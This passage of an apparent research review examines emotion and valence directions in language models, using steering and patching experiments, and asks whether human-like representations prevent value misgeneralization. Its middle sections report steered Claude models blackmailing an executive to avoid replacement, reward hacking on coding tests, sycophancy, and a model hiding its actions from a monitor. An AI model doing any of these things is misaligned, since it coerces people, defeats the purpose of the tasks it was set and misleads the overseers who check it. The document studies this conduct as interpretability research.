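A chatbot that answers questions about train times might represent that a customer sounds miserable but give the same answer it would give anyone else. Neither a close match with human ratings nor an accurate classifier, such as those of Choi and Weber, can rule this out. To find out whether a valence direction affects behaviour, researchers have to alter the activations and check whether the model's output changes.

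### Steering and patching

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs:

*h* → *h* + *αv*,

where *v* is the direction under test and *α* sets the strength. If the model uses the direction, adding it should move behaviour one way and subtracting it should move behaviour the other way. Any large enough push can disrupt a model, so researchers also try random vectors of the same length. Another check is whether answers that have nothing to do with emotion stay the same. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), steering Qwen3-VL, a model that handles pictures and text, changed its answer about the emotion in a photograph of a face 47% of the time on average. Its answer about the person's gender changed only 2% of the time.

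The same study shows that similarity between vectors can be a poor guide to their effects. Emotion vectors derived from text had a cosine similarity of only about .2 to .3 with those derived from images, but both changed the model's interpretation of images in much the same way.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. A researcher runs the model on good news and on a neutral sentence about the same event, then repeats the neutral run with the good-news activations swapped in at one layer. If the model responds more as it would to good news, the swapped activations carry information that affects the response. Repeating the swap at each layer in turn shows where the effect is strongest.

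Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, applied patching to three small models (Llama-3.2-1B and two versions of Qwen2.5), using 100 sets of one positive, one negative and one neutral sentence. In one set, the writer gets accepted into a dream PhD program, gets rejected from it, or receives an email about it. The score for a response was the average log probability of next words such as "congratulations" minus that of words such as "noted" and "sorry". Bad news had its strongest effect 14 to 27% of the way through the network, and good news 53 to 66%.

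Good news raised the score and bad news lowered it in 69% of sets for Llama and in 80% and 85% for the two Qwen models. The models were therefore responding to more than the topic, because if they had responded only to the mention of a PhD program, the score would have shifted in the same direction both times.

But a model that only recognised the words "accepted" and "rejected" would also pass this test. Venkatesh suggests that words for bad outcomes may be easier to detect without context, which would explain why bad news takes effect so early. To check, a researcher could use bad news that contains no such word, for example "The clinic wants me to come in today and bring my husband". If the effect still peaked early, vocabulary could not explain it.

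Venkatesh also steered the models on 50 neutral sentences. Adding the good-news direction made the response warmer for 92 to 100% of them, and subtracting it made the response colder for 70 to 84%. The bad-news direction had a weak effect in the Qwen models and pushed Llama's score the wrong way. Patching can therefore identify a layer that matters without identifying a direction there that controls valence.

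### What Claude prefers

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the emotion vectors they had found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 affect its preferences. They listed 64 activities, from explaining science in simple terms to helping with a terrorist attack, and had Claude choose one from each pair, with every pair presented in both orders. They used the 4,032 choices to score the activities with Elo, a chess rating system in which a win over a stronger opponent counts for more. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" 1,374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" 583.

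They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the emotion vectors activated while it read the description. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" vector's activation correlated with the Elo score at .71, and the "hostile" vector's at −.74.

Some of this correlation comes from the contrast between harmful activities and everything else. Excluding the 16 activities that Sofroniew and colleagues class as unsafe or misaligned from their published scores lowers the correlation for "blissful" to about .50. There are also clear exceptions. Claude's favourite activity, openly admitting uncertainty, hardly activates "blissful", and working on something boring activates it quite strongly despite having a low Elo score.

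For the causal test, Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude while it read the descriptions of half the activities, leaving the other half unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, the chance of choosing an activity with a lead of *D* points is

*P* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

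If Claude would otherwise choose two activities equally often, it would therefore choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. These effects are substantial but small compared with the range of scores. Raising fraud's score by 212 points would still leave it near the bottom of the list.

Sofroniew and colleagues repeated the experiment with 35 emotion vectors. The better a vector's activation had predicted Claude's preferences, the more steering with it changed them (r = .85). Valence explains much of this pattern, since Claude's valence ratings of the emotion words correlated with how well each emotion's vector predicted preference (r = .76).

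The activations of "blissful" and "hostile" predicted preferences about equally well at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. The correlations alone would not have shown which layers matter for the choice.

Some of the 212 points may come from Claude misreading the activity rather than liking it more. The added vector was half as long as the average activation at that layer (a strength of 0.5), and at this strength Claude began to lose track of what it was reading. When asked to describe defrauding elderly people while steered with "blissful", it wrote about spreading happiness and creating wonderful memories. At a strength of 0.3, it still recognised the fraud but called it "delightful and heartwarming".

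### Blackmail, cheating and sycophancy

Much weaker steering changed Claude's behaviour in longer tests. In one scenario, Claude plays an AI assistant that reads a company's emails and discovers that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues measured how often Claude used the affair to blackmail the executive. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone.

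The researchers also gave Claude programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. In one, it had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The numbers in each test list happened to be evenly spaced, so Claude could cheat by using a shortcut formula that gave the right totals. Meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose is called reward hacking.

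| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22% | 30% |
| towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven such programming tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. The rate fell from about 65% with strong steering away from "calm" to about 10% with strong steering towards it.

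Valence alone does not explain these changes. Desperation and sadness are both unpleasant, but steering towards desperation made blackmail more common, while steering towards "sad" made it less common. Steering towards "happy" also made it less common. Steering away from "nervous", another unpleasant emotion, made blackmail more common, and Claude's reasoning became confident and showed few moral doubts. Steering towards anger raised the blackmail rate at low strength but not at high strength, when Claude tended to tell the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

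Steering Claude towards the pleasant emotions "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear, while steering away from them made it harsher. For example, when a user believed that their paintings predicted the future, Claude without steering politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. With "loving" steering, it told the user they might be painting with "extraordinary intuition". A developer who tried to prevent blackmail by making a model calmer might therefore also make it worse at correcting people.

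Steering along valence and arousal axes also changes behaviour in smaller models. Sun and colleagues found that it changed the emotional tone of Llama 3.1-8B's writing, how often it refused requests and how often it agreed with a user's stated opinion. Changing arousal affected refusal and agreement more consistently than changing valence. Raising arousal made Llama agree with users more, whereas Claude became more sycophantic when steered towards "calm". The two studies used different models and different tests of sycophancy, but the contrast suggests that steering towards a given valence and arousal does not always have the same effect on behaviour.

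### Emotions or situations?

Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that emotion vectors may represent situations rather than emotions. A desperate character in a story usually has few options left and little time. A vector extracted from such stories might represent those circumstances, and be associated with desperation only because people describe them in emotional language. Steering with "desperate" would then make Claude behave like an agent that is running out of options.

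Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, steering with positive emotions made the model take destructive actions more often, while steering with negative ones made it stop and think. In another, activation of the "desperate" vector rose while the model was stuck on a task and fell once it found a way to cheat. Peiris finds these results hard to reconcile if emotions drive the behaviour, but easy to explain if the vectors track whether the model has a clear way forward.

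Some of Peiris's supporting arguments are weak. Claude cheated under "desperate" steering without writing desperately, which Peiris takes as evidence against the emotional reading, but people can also be desperate without showing it. Peiris also finds it odd that a model's "satisfied" representation became more active as the model presented an incorrect proof, but a person who believed the proof would be satisfied too.

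The direction affects behaviour, but it is uncertain whether it should count as a representation of emotion, because no vector extracted from stories can separate an emotion from the situations that usually come with it. It is also uncertain whether monitoring emotion vectors would detect every kind of dangerous behaviour. Peiris points out that Anthropic used other tools to analyse episodes in which the model hid what it had done, and did not report the emotion vectors. If those vectors stayed flat during the episodes, a monitor based on them would have missed the deception.

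### Does steering only change the tone?

A simpler objection is that steering changes the tone of the text, and the tone then changes the behaviour. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If steering makes Claude's reasoning sound frantic, a frantic decision may be the most natural way to continue. Some transcripts fit this account. When steered away from "calm", for example, Claude wrote "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH" before choosing blackmail.

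Sun and colleagues propose a version of this idea, which they call lexical mediation. Refusals tend to begin with a few words, such as "sorry", and agreement with others, such as "sure". The two groups lie in different parts of the valence–arousal plane, so steering makes one group more likely than the other, and the rest of the reply follows from how it began. They don't rule out that steering may also work in other ways, such as by affecting planning.

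The cheating results are harder to explain this way, since "desperate" steering made Claude cheat on every attempt at the list task, and its writing showed no obvious emotion. But a reader may miss a subtle change in wording that still influences the model. To completely rule out the text as the cause, researchers have to keep every word the same.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) does this using the model's cache. As a language model reads, it stores lists of numbers for each token in the cache, which it uses when it processes later tokens, through a mechanism called attention. Steering the model while it reads a passage changes the stored numbers without changing the passage.

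Berg and Kaiser tested seven models with public weights. For each one, they made a valence vector from short passages, half about contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity, and half about distress, frustration, weariness and dread. They told the model it was in one of two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and asked it to describe its experience there. The model visited each zone six times, then chose which one to continue in.

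In one version, Berg and Kaiser steered the model while it wrote about one of the zones. Under negative steering, the model described flickering lights and crushing silence, and it later tended to avoid that zone. On its own, this result could be due entirely to the words the model had written.

In the fixed-text version, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then had it read the same conversation again and steered it only during the parts about one zone. They turned the steering off before the choice. The measure of preference was

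*m* = log *p*(steered zone) − log *p*(other zone),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gives to a zone's name. They subtracted the value of *m* for the same conversation with no steering at all, so any difference had to come from the cache.

The model favoured that zone more when the steering had been more positive, and less when it had been more negative. The effect was robust in five of the seven models (OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B), but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Random directions had much smaller effects, as did directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow.

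Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would rather avoid, to test whether positive steering had simply made the model more likely to name the steered zone. The effect reversed in every model that had shown it before, with the model naming the negatively steered zone more often. If steering had only made one name more likely, it would have pushed both answers toward the same zone. Most models could also still repeat their first description of a zone word for word after steering, so steering had not simply disrupted their record of what they had read.

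The fixed-text design therefore rules out that valence affects choice only through the words the model writes. But the effect could still depend on how the model interprets those words, if the cache makes it treat an ordinary description as a more pleasant one. Nor does the experiment show that valence affected Claude's blackmail or cheating independently of what Claude wrote, because Sofroniew and colleagues did not hold the text fixed. The choice in Berg and Kaiser's experiment was also between two meaningless labels, with nothing at stake. They suggest next using the same method with tasks that the model already likes or dislikes.

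Both studies also leave open how much valence affects behaviour without steering. Steering shows how behaviour changes when activations are pushed along a direction, possibly further than they would ever go in normal use. Subtracting the "desperate" vector reduced blackmail from 22% to 0%, which suggests that the vector normally contributes. But subtracting a fixed amount can push the activations past neutral into the opposite state. A better test is to set only the activations' component along the vector to zero and see how the behaviour changes.

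### What the valence attaches to

In Berg and Kaiser's main experiment, the model might have avoided a zone because it had felt bad there, or because the zone seemed a bad place. To separate these possibilities, they rewrote the conversation so that someone called Maya visited the zones and described them. Steering during Maya's visits changed the model's choice about as much as steering during its own visits had, with ratios between the two effects of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested.

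When Berg and Kaiser asked the model which zone a third person, Sam, would choose, the steering swayed its prediction at least as much as it swayed the model's own choice, although Sam had never been to either zone. The steering seems to have made the model treat the zone itself as good or bad, whoever was choosing. But when the model and Maya both visited the zones in one conversation, the model's own choice depended slightly more on its own visits, and its prediction for Maya slightly more on hers.

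Psychologists call a similar effect in animals conditioned place preference. A rat that receives a pleasant drug in one chamber will later spend more time there, even without the drug. Berg and Kaiser point out that the models, unlike rats, formed the preference just as readily when someone else had made the visit.

One experiment comes closer to testing whether a model acts on its own current state. Berg and Kaiser steered OLMo-2-32B and gave it a tool that would turn the steering off, without telling it what the steering did. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 21% under weaker negative steering, 7% under random steering and 4 to 5% under positive steering. It did not seek out positive steering significantly more often than an unsteered model did. However, the model could read its own replies, so it may have been reacting to gloomy text in them.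 The test covered only one model.

### When models start to use valence

Berg and Kaiser also compared OLMo-2-32B at four stages of training. In the base model, which had learned only to predict text, hidden valence had almost no effect on choice. The effect grew during training on example answers, but most of it appeared during direct preference optimisation, when developers train a model on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. The valence direction hardly changed between stages. The base model therefore already represented valence in much the same way as the final model but barely acted on it, a difference that a study of correlations would miss.

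The base model may have been bad at answering the question, which would explain part of this result. It also took little account of the visible descriptions, even when one zone sounded pleasant and the other frightening. The fair conclusion is that training taught the model to choose between options according to their valence, whether visible or hidden.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the preferences of Claude's base model among the 64 activities closely matched those of the final model, except that the final model liked unsafe and misaligned activities less. A base model can therefore already have orderly preferences about activities described in words. Testing whether those preferences depend on its emotion vectors would require steering the base model too.

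### Passing emotions and lasting moods

*SCoPE* (2026), a study of emotion recognition in conversations, summarises psychological research on "emotional inertia", the tendency of a person's feelings to carry over into what they feel next before fading. For example, someone who has just had terrible news will stay sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

Claude's emotion vectors, by contrast, track whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text, regardless of who has it. The same vectors respond to Claude's own replies, a user's message and a character in a story. In eight conversations where the user's emotion called for a reply with a different emotion, the vectors' activations at the end of the user's message correlated at only .11 with those just before Claude's answer. Activations just before the answer correlated at .87 with those during it, so they reflect the emotional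 content of what Claude is about to write.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting mood. They wrote conversations in which a character has an emotion but hides it or talks about something else, and trained a classifier to recognise the emotion from the model's activations. It picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of conversation, compared with 7% for random guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content. The classifier had probably learned quirks of its training conversations, and the researchers found no convincing sign of a lasting mood.

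Earlier emotions can still have an influence. When a user described an anniversary party, the "happy" vector stayed lower in Claude's later layers if the user had first said their marriage had been "really hard" than if they had said "really good", even though the description of the party was identical. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that Claude may look up earlier emotions through attention when it needs them, instead of keeping them active. Berg and Kaiser's results show that, at least in other models, valence stored this way can affect a later choice. But what their models stored is more like a memory that a place was unpleasant than a bad mood that continues after leaving it.

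A human-like emotion map is compatible with all of this, because it shows only which emotions resemble one another, not how long an emotion lasts or whose it is. The main axis of Claude's map broadly follows human ratings of valence, and some of Claude's emotion vectors influence its behaviour in recognisably human ways, such as desperation leading to cheating. This is good evidence that Claude uses concepts of emotion similar to people's, but weak evidence that it has emotional states that work like a person's. A calm reading at one moment is a poor guide to the next paragraph, so anyone monitoring a model has to keep measuring throughout the conversation.

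## Do differences from human representations predict value misgeneralization?

A model that uses valence to make choices may also rely on it where people would not. Suppose a company trains a model to protect forum users from cruelty. In the training examples, the cruel posts are unpleasant to read and the acceptable ones are pleasant. The model learns to sort these perfectly, but it later deletes a widow's post about her husband's last days because it is also unpleasant to read. Human moderators would have kept it. This is an example of value misgeneralization, in which a model stays capable but extends a learned value to new cases in a way people would not.

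Two other failures can produce the same behaviour. If the model had misunderstood the post, the problem would be a lack of ability. If the moderators had labelled accounts of bereavement as cruel, the model would have learned correctly from mislabelled examples.

The idea of value misgeneralization comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* defines goal misgeneralization as what happens when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but appears to pursue something else, and so earns little of the reward it was trained on. Researchers can't simply count a reward for values such as kindness, so they have to ask people how they would judge the new cases.

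Someone who expects human-like representations to prevent such failures could mean any of three things:

- A learner will extend human values to new cases more accurately if it finds the same things similar as people do.
- The similarities inside a model predict how training it on one value changes its behaviour on others.
- A model will misjudge new cases where its representation of valence differs from people's.

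Only the last of these is about valence, and it could be false even if the other two are true.

### How similarity carries a value to new cases

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, argue mathematically that judging similarity as humans do helps a learner. They imagine a robot penalized for stealing candy. It should then avoid other acts its owner considers harmful without trying each one first, which it can do only if it treats those acts as similar to stealing candy.

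Their learner uses kernel regression, which predicts the score of a new act from the scores of known acts and gives more weight to similar ones. The kernel is the function that measures similarity. The prediction is

*ŷ* = *K*\*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y*,

where *y* holds the known scores, *K*\* the similarities between the new act and the known ones, and *K* the similarities among the known ones. The inverse, *K*⁻¹, keeps two nearly identical known acts from counting as two separate pieces of evidence.

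Suppose a person gives a score of −1 to both stealing sweets from a shop and taking a colleague's lunch, and the new act is keeping a lost wallet. If the new act is equally similar to both known ones, the formula becomes

*ŷ* = *c*(*y*₀ + *y*₁)/(*s* + *k*),

where *c* is the similarity of the new act to each known act, *k* is the similarity between the known acts, and *s* is the variance, or the similarity of an act to itself. With *s* = 1, a learner that shares the person's similarities can be compared with two that don't.

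| Learner | *c* | *k* | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| has the same similarities as the person | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.93 |
| finds the new act less similar to the known ones | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| finds the known acts less similar to each other | 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.27 |

Each mistaken learner has one similarity wrong by 0.4. Getting *c* wrong changes the prediction by 0.53 and makes the learner too lenient about the wallet, while getting *k* wrong changes it by 0.34 and makes the learner too harsh, because it treats two similar thefts as more independent than they are. When the mistakes in *c* and *k* are the same size, the prediction error from *c* is (*s* + *k*′)/*c* times the error from *k*, where *k*′ is the learner's mistaken value of *k*. This ratio is at least 1 if similarities are never negative and never exceed *s*. Wynn and colleagues reach the same conclusion for larger numbers of acts,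 assuming for simplicity that all similarities of the same kind are equal.

In this example, the learner always disapproves of keeping the wallet, and only the strength of its disapproval changes. A more serious error is possible when the known acts have opposite scores. Suppose the person gives −1 to insulting a stranger and +1 to comforting a child. With *s* = 1, the general two-act formula then reduces to

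*ŷ* = (*c*₁ − *c*₀)/(1 − *k*),

where *c*₀ is the new act's similarity to the insult and *c*₁ its similarity to the comforting. The new act is telling a patient that they have cancer. The person sees this as a way of caring for someone, so *c*₁ is 0.6 and *c*₀ is 0.3. With *k* = 0.2, the prediction is +0.38. A learner that groups acts by how unpleasant they are might have the two similarities the other way round. It would predict −0.38 and learn to avoid giving bad news.

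An important limit is that the argument is about how far the learner's prediction is from that of a learner with the person's sense of similarity, not from the person's actual judgment of the new act. If people's sense of similarity has little to do with the value in question, copying it won't help.

### Fifty acts and ten values

Wynn and colleagues first tested the argument in a simulation. They assigned morality scores to 50 imaginary acts and calculated the similarities between acts from those scores. They then replaced some of the scores with random ones before calculating the learner's similarities. Across more than 2,300 runs with three kinds of learner, learners earned more reward when their similarities were closer to the true ones (correlations of .65 to .75). When the match fell below a certain level, they did worse than a standard method that ignores similarity. But the simulation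 almost guarantees this result, because the similarities were calculated from the scores that the learner had to predict.

The experiments with human judgments are more informative. Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of acts, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", based on an existing collection of moral scenarios about justice. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of acts were. Another 200 people each rated the acts from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, with 20 people per scale.

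Twenty language models supplied alternative similarities. Sixteen were embedding models, and four were GPT models that rated how related two acts were. The learner was always a simple kernel regression that used one model's similarities and could not change them. It trained on 25 of the acts for 1,000 steps. At each step, it chose one of ten acts and received a reward close to people's average rating of that act. It then chose among the other 25 acts without further learning.

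The table shows how strongly each model's match with human similarities correlated with the average reward on the new acts. Wynn and colleagues calculated the match separately for all pairs of acts, pairs of practised acts, and pairs of one new and one practised act.

| Scale | All pairs | Practised pairs | New–practised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | .63 | .50 | .77 |
| Integrity | .61 | .53 | .77 |
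| Loyalty | .60 | .45 | .75 |
| Social status | .55 | .42 | .73 |
| Compassion | .53 | .54 | .69 |
| Popularity | .45 | .40 | .62 |
| Honesty | .41 | .35 | .60 |
| Fairness | .35 | .35 | .57 |
| Enjoyability | .23 | .27 | .50 |
| Difficulty | −.24 | −.48 | −.06 |

For nine of the ten scales, models with more human-like similarities led to better choices among new acts. For each of these nine, matching human similarities between new and practised acts mattered more than matching those among practised acts, as the theory predicts.

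Difficulty is the exception. Wynn and colleagues describe the effect on new acts as not significant, although the correlations are negative. They suspect that how hard an act is depends on who does it, so the ratings reflect less of a shared human view. People may also not consider difficulty when judging how similar two acts are.

Enjoyability, which runs from very unpleasant to very enjoyable, is the closest of the ten scales to valence, but it has the weakest of the nine positive results. Because the acts are about justice, judgments of their overall similarity may reflect right and wrong more than pleasantness. The experiment is stronger evidence that human-like similarity is linked to learning moral values than that it is linked to learning what people find pleasant.

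The effect on safety during practice was mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with more human-like similarities chose slightly more bad acts, defined as those rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these acts were just under the cutoff and that the same learners chose far fewer severely bad ones.

### Human-like similarity or a better model?

Of the twenty models, GPT-4 had the most human-like similarities, with a correlation of .40, compared with .06 for Doc2Vec, a much older method. GPT-4 is also better at almost everything else, so its similarities could help a learner because they are more accurate in general, and their match to people could be a by-product of that accuracy.

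Wynn and colleagues did not control for the models' general quality. If quality correlated at .70 with both human-likeness and reward, controlling for it would reduce the correlation between them for morality from .63 to less than .30. But quality probably doesn't fully explain how closely a model matches people, since GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only .15 on that match, while two small embedding models built to recognise paraphrases scored above .31.

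The small number of models is also a problem. Wynn and colleagues report nearly all the correlations as significant at *p* < .0001. But with 20 models, even the usual 5% level requires a correlation of about .44, so they presumably counted each model's 100 runs separately. Runs of the same model share the same similarities, so they are not independent evidence about whether human-like models do better.

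Two further experiments address part of the problem. In one, Wynn and colleagues replaced the similarities with a measure based only on the length of each description. On new acts, the learner that used human similarities earned an average morality score of 71.3, compared with 51.6 for the learner that used length. When the reward was length, the human similarities led to worse results during practice (70.2 against 80.4). Human similarities are therefore more useful for some tasks than others, but text length is such a poor guide to morality that almost any sensible measure would beat it.

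The other experiment is more persuasive. Wynn and colleagues gradually mixed human similarities into each model's own, and every model's performance improved. Each model was compared with itself, so differences between good and bad models can't explain the improvement. But it could still come from the added information, since people had judged the same acts used in the test. Researchers could test this by mixing in similarities that are equally informative about the acts but arranged differently from people's.

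Language models that chose acts directly gained much less from human-like similarity. When nine of them were given the options and their earlier rewards as text, the correlation between human-likeness and reward was only .10. Most chose fewer than one immoral act on average, which left little room for improvement. These models had already learned much about human morality in training, and more recent ones would probably do even better on the test.

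### Why a moderate match could be worse than a poor one

In Wynn and colleagues' theory, a closer match with people is always better. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) argues that the relationship can instead be U-shaped in few-shot learning, where a model learns a new category from a handful of examples.

They imagine a teacher who sees a new object and describes it to a student through comparisons, such as "it is closer to the cat than to the chair". If the student would disagree with a proportion *ε* of these comparisons, each one carries

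*C* = 1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)

bits of usable information. With no disagreement, *C* is 1. With 10% disagreement it is 0.53, so the student needs nearly twice as many comparisons, and with 50% it is 0, so the student learns nothing. But with 90% disagreement it is 0.53 again, because a student who knows that most of the teacher's answers are the wrong way round can reverse them all.

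The same reasoning applies to valence. A few labelled examples would be enough to correct a model whose valence axis is perfectly reversed, but it would take far more to correct a model that places half of all situations on the wrong side with no pattern to its mistakes.

To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image-recognition models with over 425,000 human similarity judgments. On photographs that usually fool such models, the five most human-like models were right 59.9% of the time, the five least human-like 30.9%, and the five closest to average human-likeness 10.3%. Few-shot learning showed a similar pattern. When the human similarity judgments and the new task both involved ordinary photographs, how closely models matched people explained about 20% of the variance in how well they learned from a single example.

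Unlike Wynn and colleagues, Sucholutsky and Griffiths controlled for each model's accuracy on ordinary photographs. With this control, robustness to unusual images had small but significant correlations (.11 to .24) with a score that is high when a model is either much more or much less human-like than average.

The evidence that a poor match can be an advantage is weaker than the evidence that a close match can be. In the theory, students at the low end of the U disagree with most comparisons, but a real model with a low score may have similarities that are unrelated to people's similarity judgments. Some of the successful models at the low end also belong to one family, BEiT, whose members all match people very poorly but do well at few-shot learning. Something else about how BEiT models work may explain their success.

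The two studies also used different kinds of learner. Wynn and colleagues used kernel regression, which had to take the similarities as they were. Sucholutsky and Griffiths trained a new classifier on each model's activations. A classifier can give more weight to the features that matter for a task, so a model with unusual similarities can still do well if it contains the right features. Developers who train a language model on a value usually change its internal weights too, which can change the similarities themselves. Wynn and colleagues' results may therefore overstate how much the original similarities limit a modern model.

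Sucholutsky and Griffiths also found that the effect weakened when the new task used greyscale images of clothing, and weakened further with handwritten digits. How closely a model matches people on one kind of item is a less useful guide to its performance on another, so a model that arranges emotion words as people do may still judge acts differently from people.

### How training on one value spreads to others

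In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of training a language model directly on a value. They took 66 values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, from the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Using two training methods, they trained copies of four base models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, and tested each copy on all 66.

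The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If *a* is the average score for following a value before training and *a*′ the score afterwards, the effect is

*G* = (*a*′ − *a*)/(1 − *a*) for an increase, and *G* = (*a*′ − *a*)/*a* for a decrease.

For example, if training on honest feedback raises the score for political accuracy from .60 to .80, it closes half of the gap to 1, so *G* is .5.

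Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. They found a direction for each value in a model's activations by contrasting responses that support the value with responses that oppose it. The more similar two values' directions were, the more training on one tended to increase the other, with a rank correlation of .45. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only .05. The highest correlation a similarity measure could reach was .89, because it gives each pair of values a single score, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

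The activations therefore contain useful information that the descriptions miss, although most of the variation remains unexplained. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted text that went against those values into its replies. Models returned to their trained values more often when the values in the set were more similar by the same measure (a correlation of .43).

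These results don't measure how far a model is from people, because Liu and colleagues compared values inside models and did not ask anyone how similar the values seem. The similarities between values were largely consistent across the four base models, each trained in two ways, with an average correlation of .84, but all the models could differ from people in the same way. It also isn't necessarily a failure when training on one value affects another, since a developer might be pleased if training on honesty also made a model fairer.

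Researchers could extend the study by asking people to rate how similar the 66 values are. They could then look for pairs that models treat as more alike than people do, and test whether training a model on one value in a pair changes its behaviour on the other in ways people object to.

A smaller study relates more closely to valence. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 15 traits, which they classed as positive (such as empathy), negative (such as deception) or neutral. They also instructed each model to express the trait. Models refused harmful requests more often with positive traits and less often with negative ones, even though the training examples for the positive traits did not all come from safety data.

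This could mean that models extend a trait partly according to whether it is good or bad. But Arora and colleagues classed the traits using their own judgment, not human ratings or the models' activations, and a model told to express violence might refuse less because it is following instructions. Creativity also doesn't fit the pattern, since they classed it as neutral but it reduced refusals more than violence or deception did. The amount of training also varied widely, from 637 examples for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

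### When resembling people is the problem

A representation that closely matches people's can also produce bad behaviour. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards desperation, it blackmailed and cheated more, as some desperate people do. A monitor that only checked whether Claude's representation of desperation was human-like would not have flagged this.

Training a model to be kind can have a similar result. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

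The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four tests, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), most models confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one might call it "an interesting response".

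Several checks suggest that warmth caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these did about as well as the originals or better. Shorter answers explained little of the effect. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest did as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem.

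Arora and colleagues, using a different training method, also found that training models on any of the 15 traits, including privacy and legality, had the side effect of making them more validating towards users. Some of that tendency may therefore come from the example conversations that developers commonly use, not from warmth alone.

Whether the warm models misgeneralized a value depends on whether we compare them with how people behave or with what people value. People often soften the truth or tell white lies to protect a relationship, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn this link between warmth and inaccuracy from human conversation. The warm models may therefore copy human behaviour quite accurately. But few people would want a friend to encourage a false belief about heart attacks, so the models fail to reflect what people value. This shows why a match with human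 behaviour is a poor substitute for asking people what they approve of. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure the models' representations, so their results can't show whether the warm models' emotion spaces became more or less like people's.

### How to test valence itself

No published study appears to have measured where a model's valence differs from people's and then checked whether the model misjudges those cases after learning a value. Wynn and colleagues compared overall similarity, and Liu and colleagues did not compare models with people.

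A direct test would have to separate errors about valence from too much reliance on it. The forum model that deleted the widow's post correctly classified it as unpleasant, as people would, but then treated unpleasant content as unacceptable. A model whose representations of valence matched human perception perfectly could make the same mistake.

Researchers would therefore need acts on which pleasantness and approval disagree, as well as acts on which they agree.

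| | People approve | People disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | comforting a lost child | praising a failing essay to please the student |
| Unpleasant | telling a patient that a tumour has spread | mocking a colleague's stammer |

One group of people would rate how pleasant each act is, and a different group would rate how much they approve of it. Using the same people for both could create a false result, because if they were in a gloomy mood, their low ratings would make the model look both too positive about an act and too approving of it.

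Before any training on the value, researchers would find the model's valence direction using ordinary words with human ratings, at a layer chosen in advance. They would then measure where each act falls on it. With the model's values converted to the human scale, the difference for act *i* is

*dᵢ* = model valence − human valence.

Next, they would train the model to judge acts, using only examples on which pleasantness and approval agree. They would test it on new acts of all four kinds and exclude any that it couldn't describe correctly, so that a lack of ability didn't count as misgeneralization. The error, *eᵢ*, is the model's approval minus people's approval, and the analysis would fit

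*eᵢ* = *a* + *b*·*dᵢ* + *g*·*vᵢ*,

where *vᵢ* is the human valence rating. A positive *g* would mean that the model relies too much on pleasantness, like the forum model. A positive *b* would mean that it approves too much of acts it represents as more pleasant than people do, which is the claim in question.

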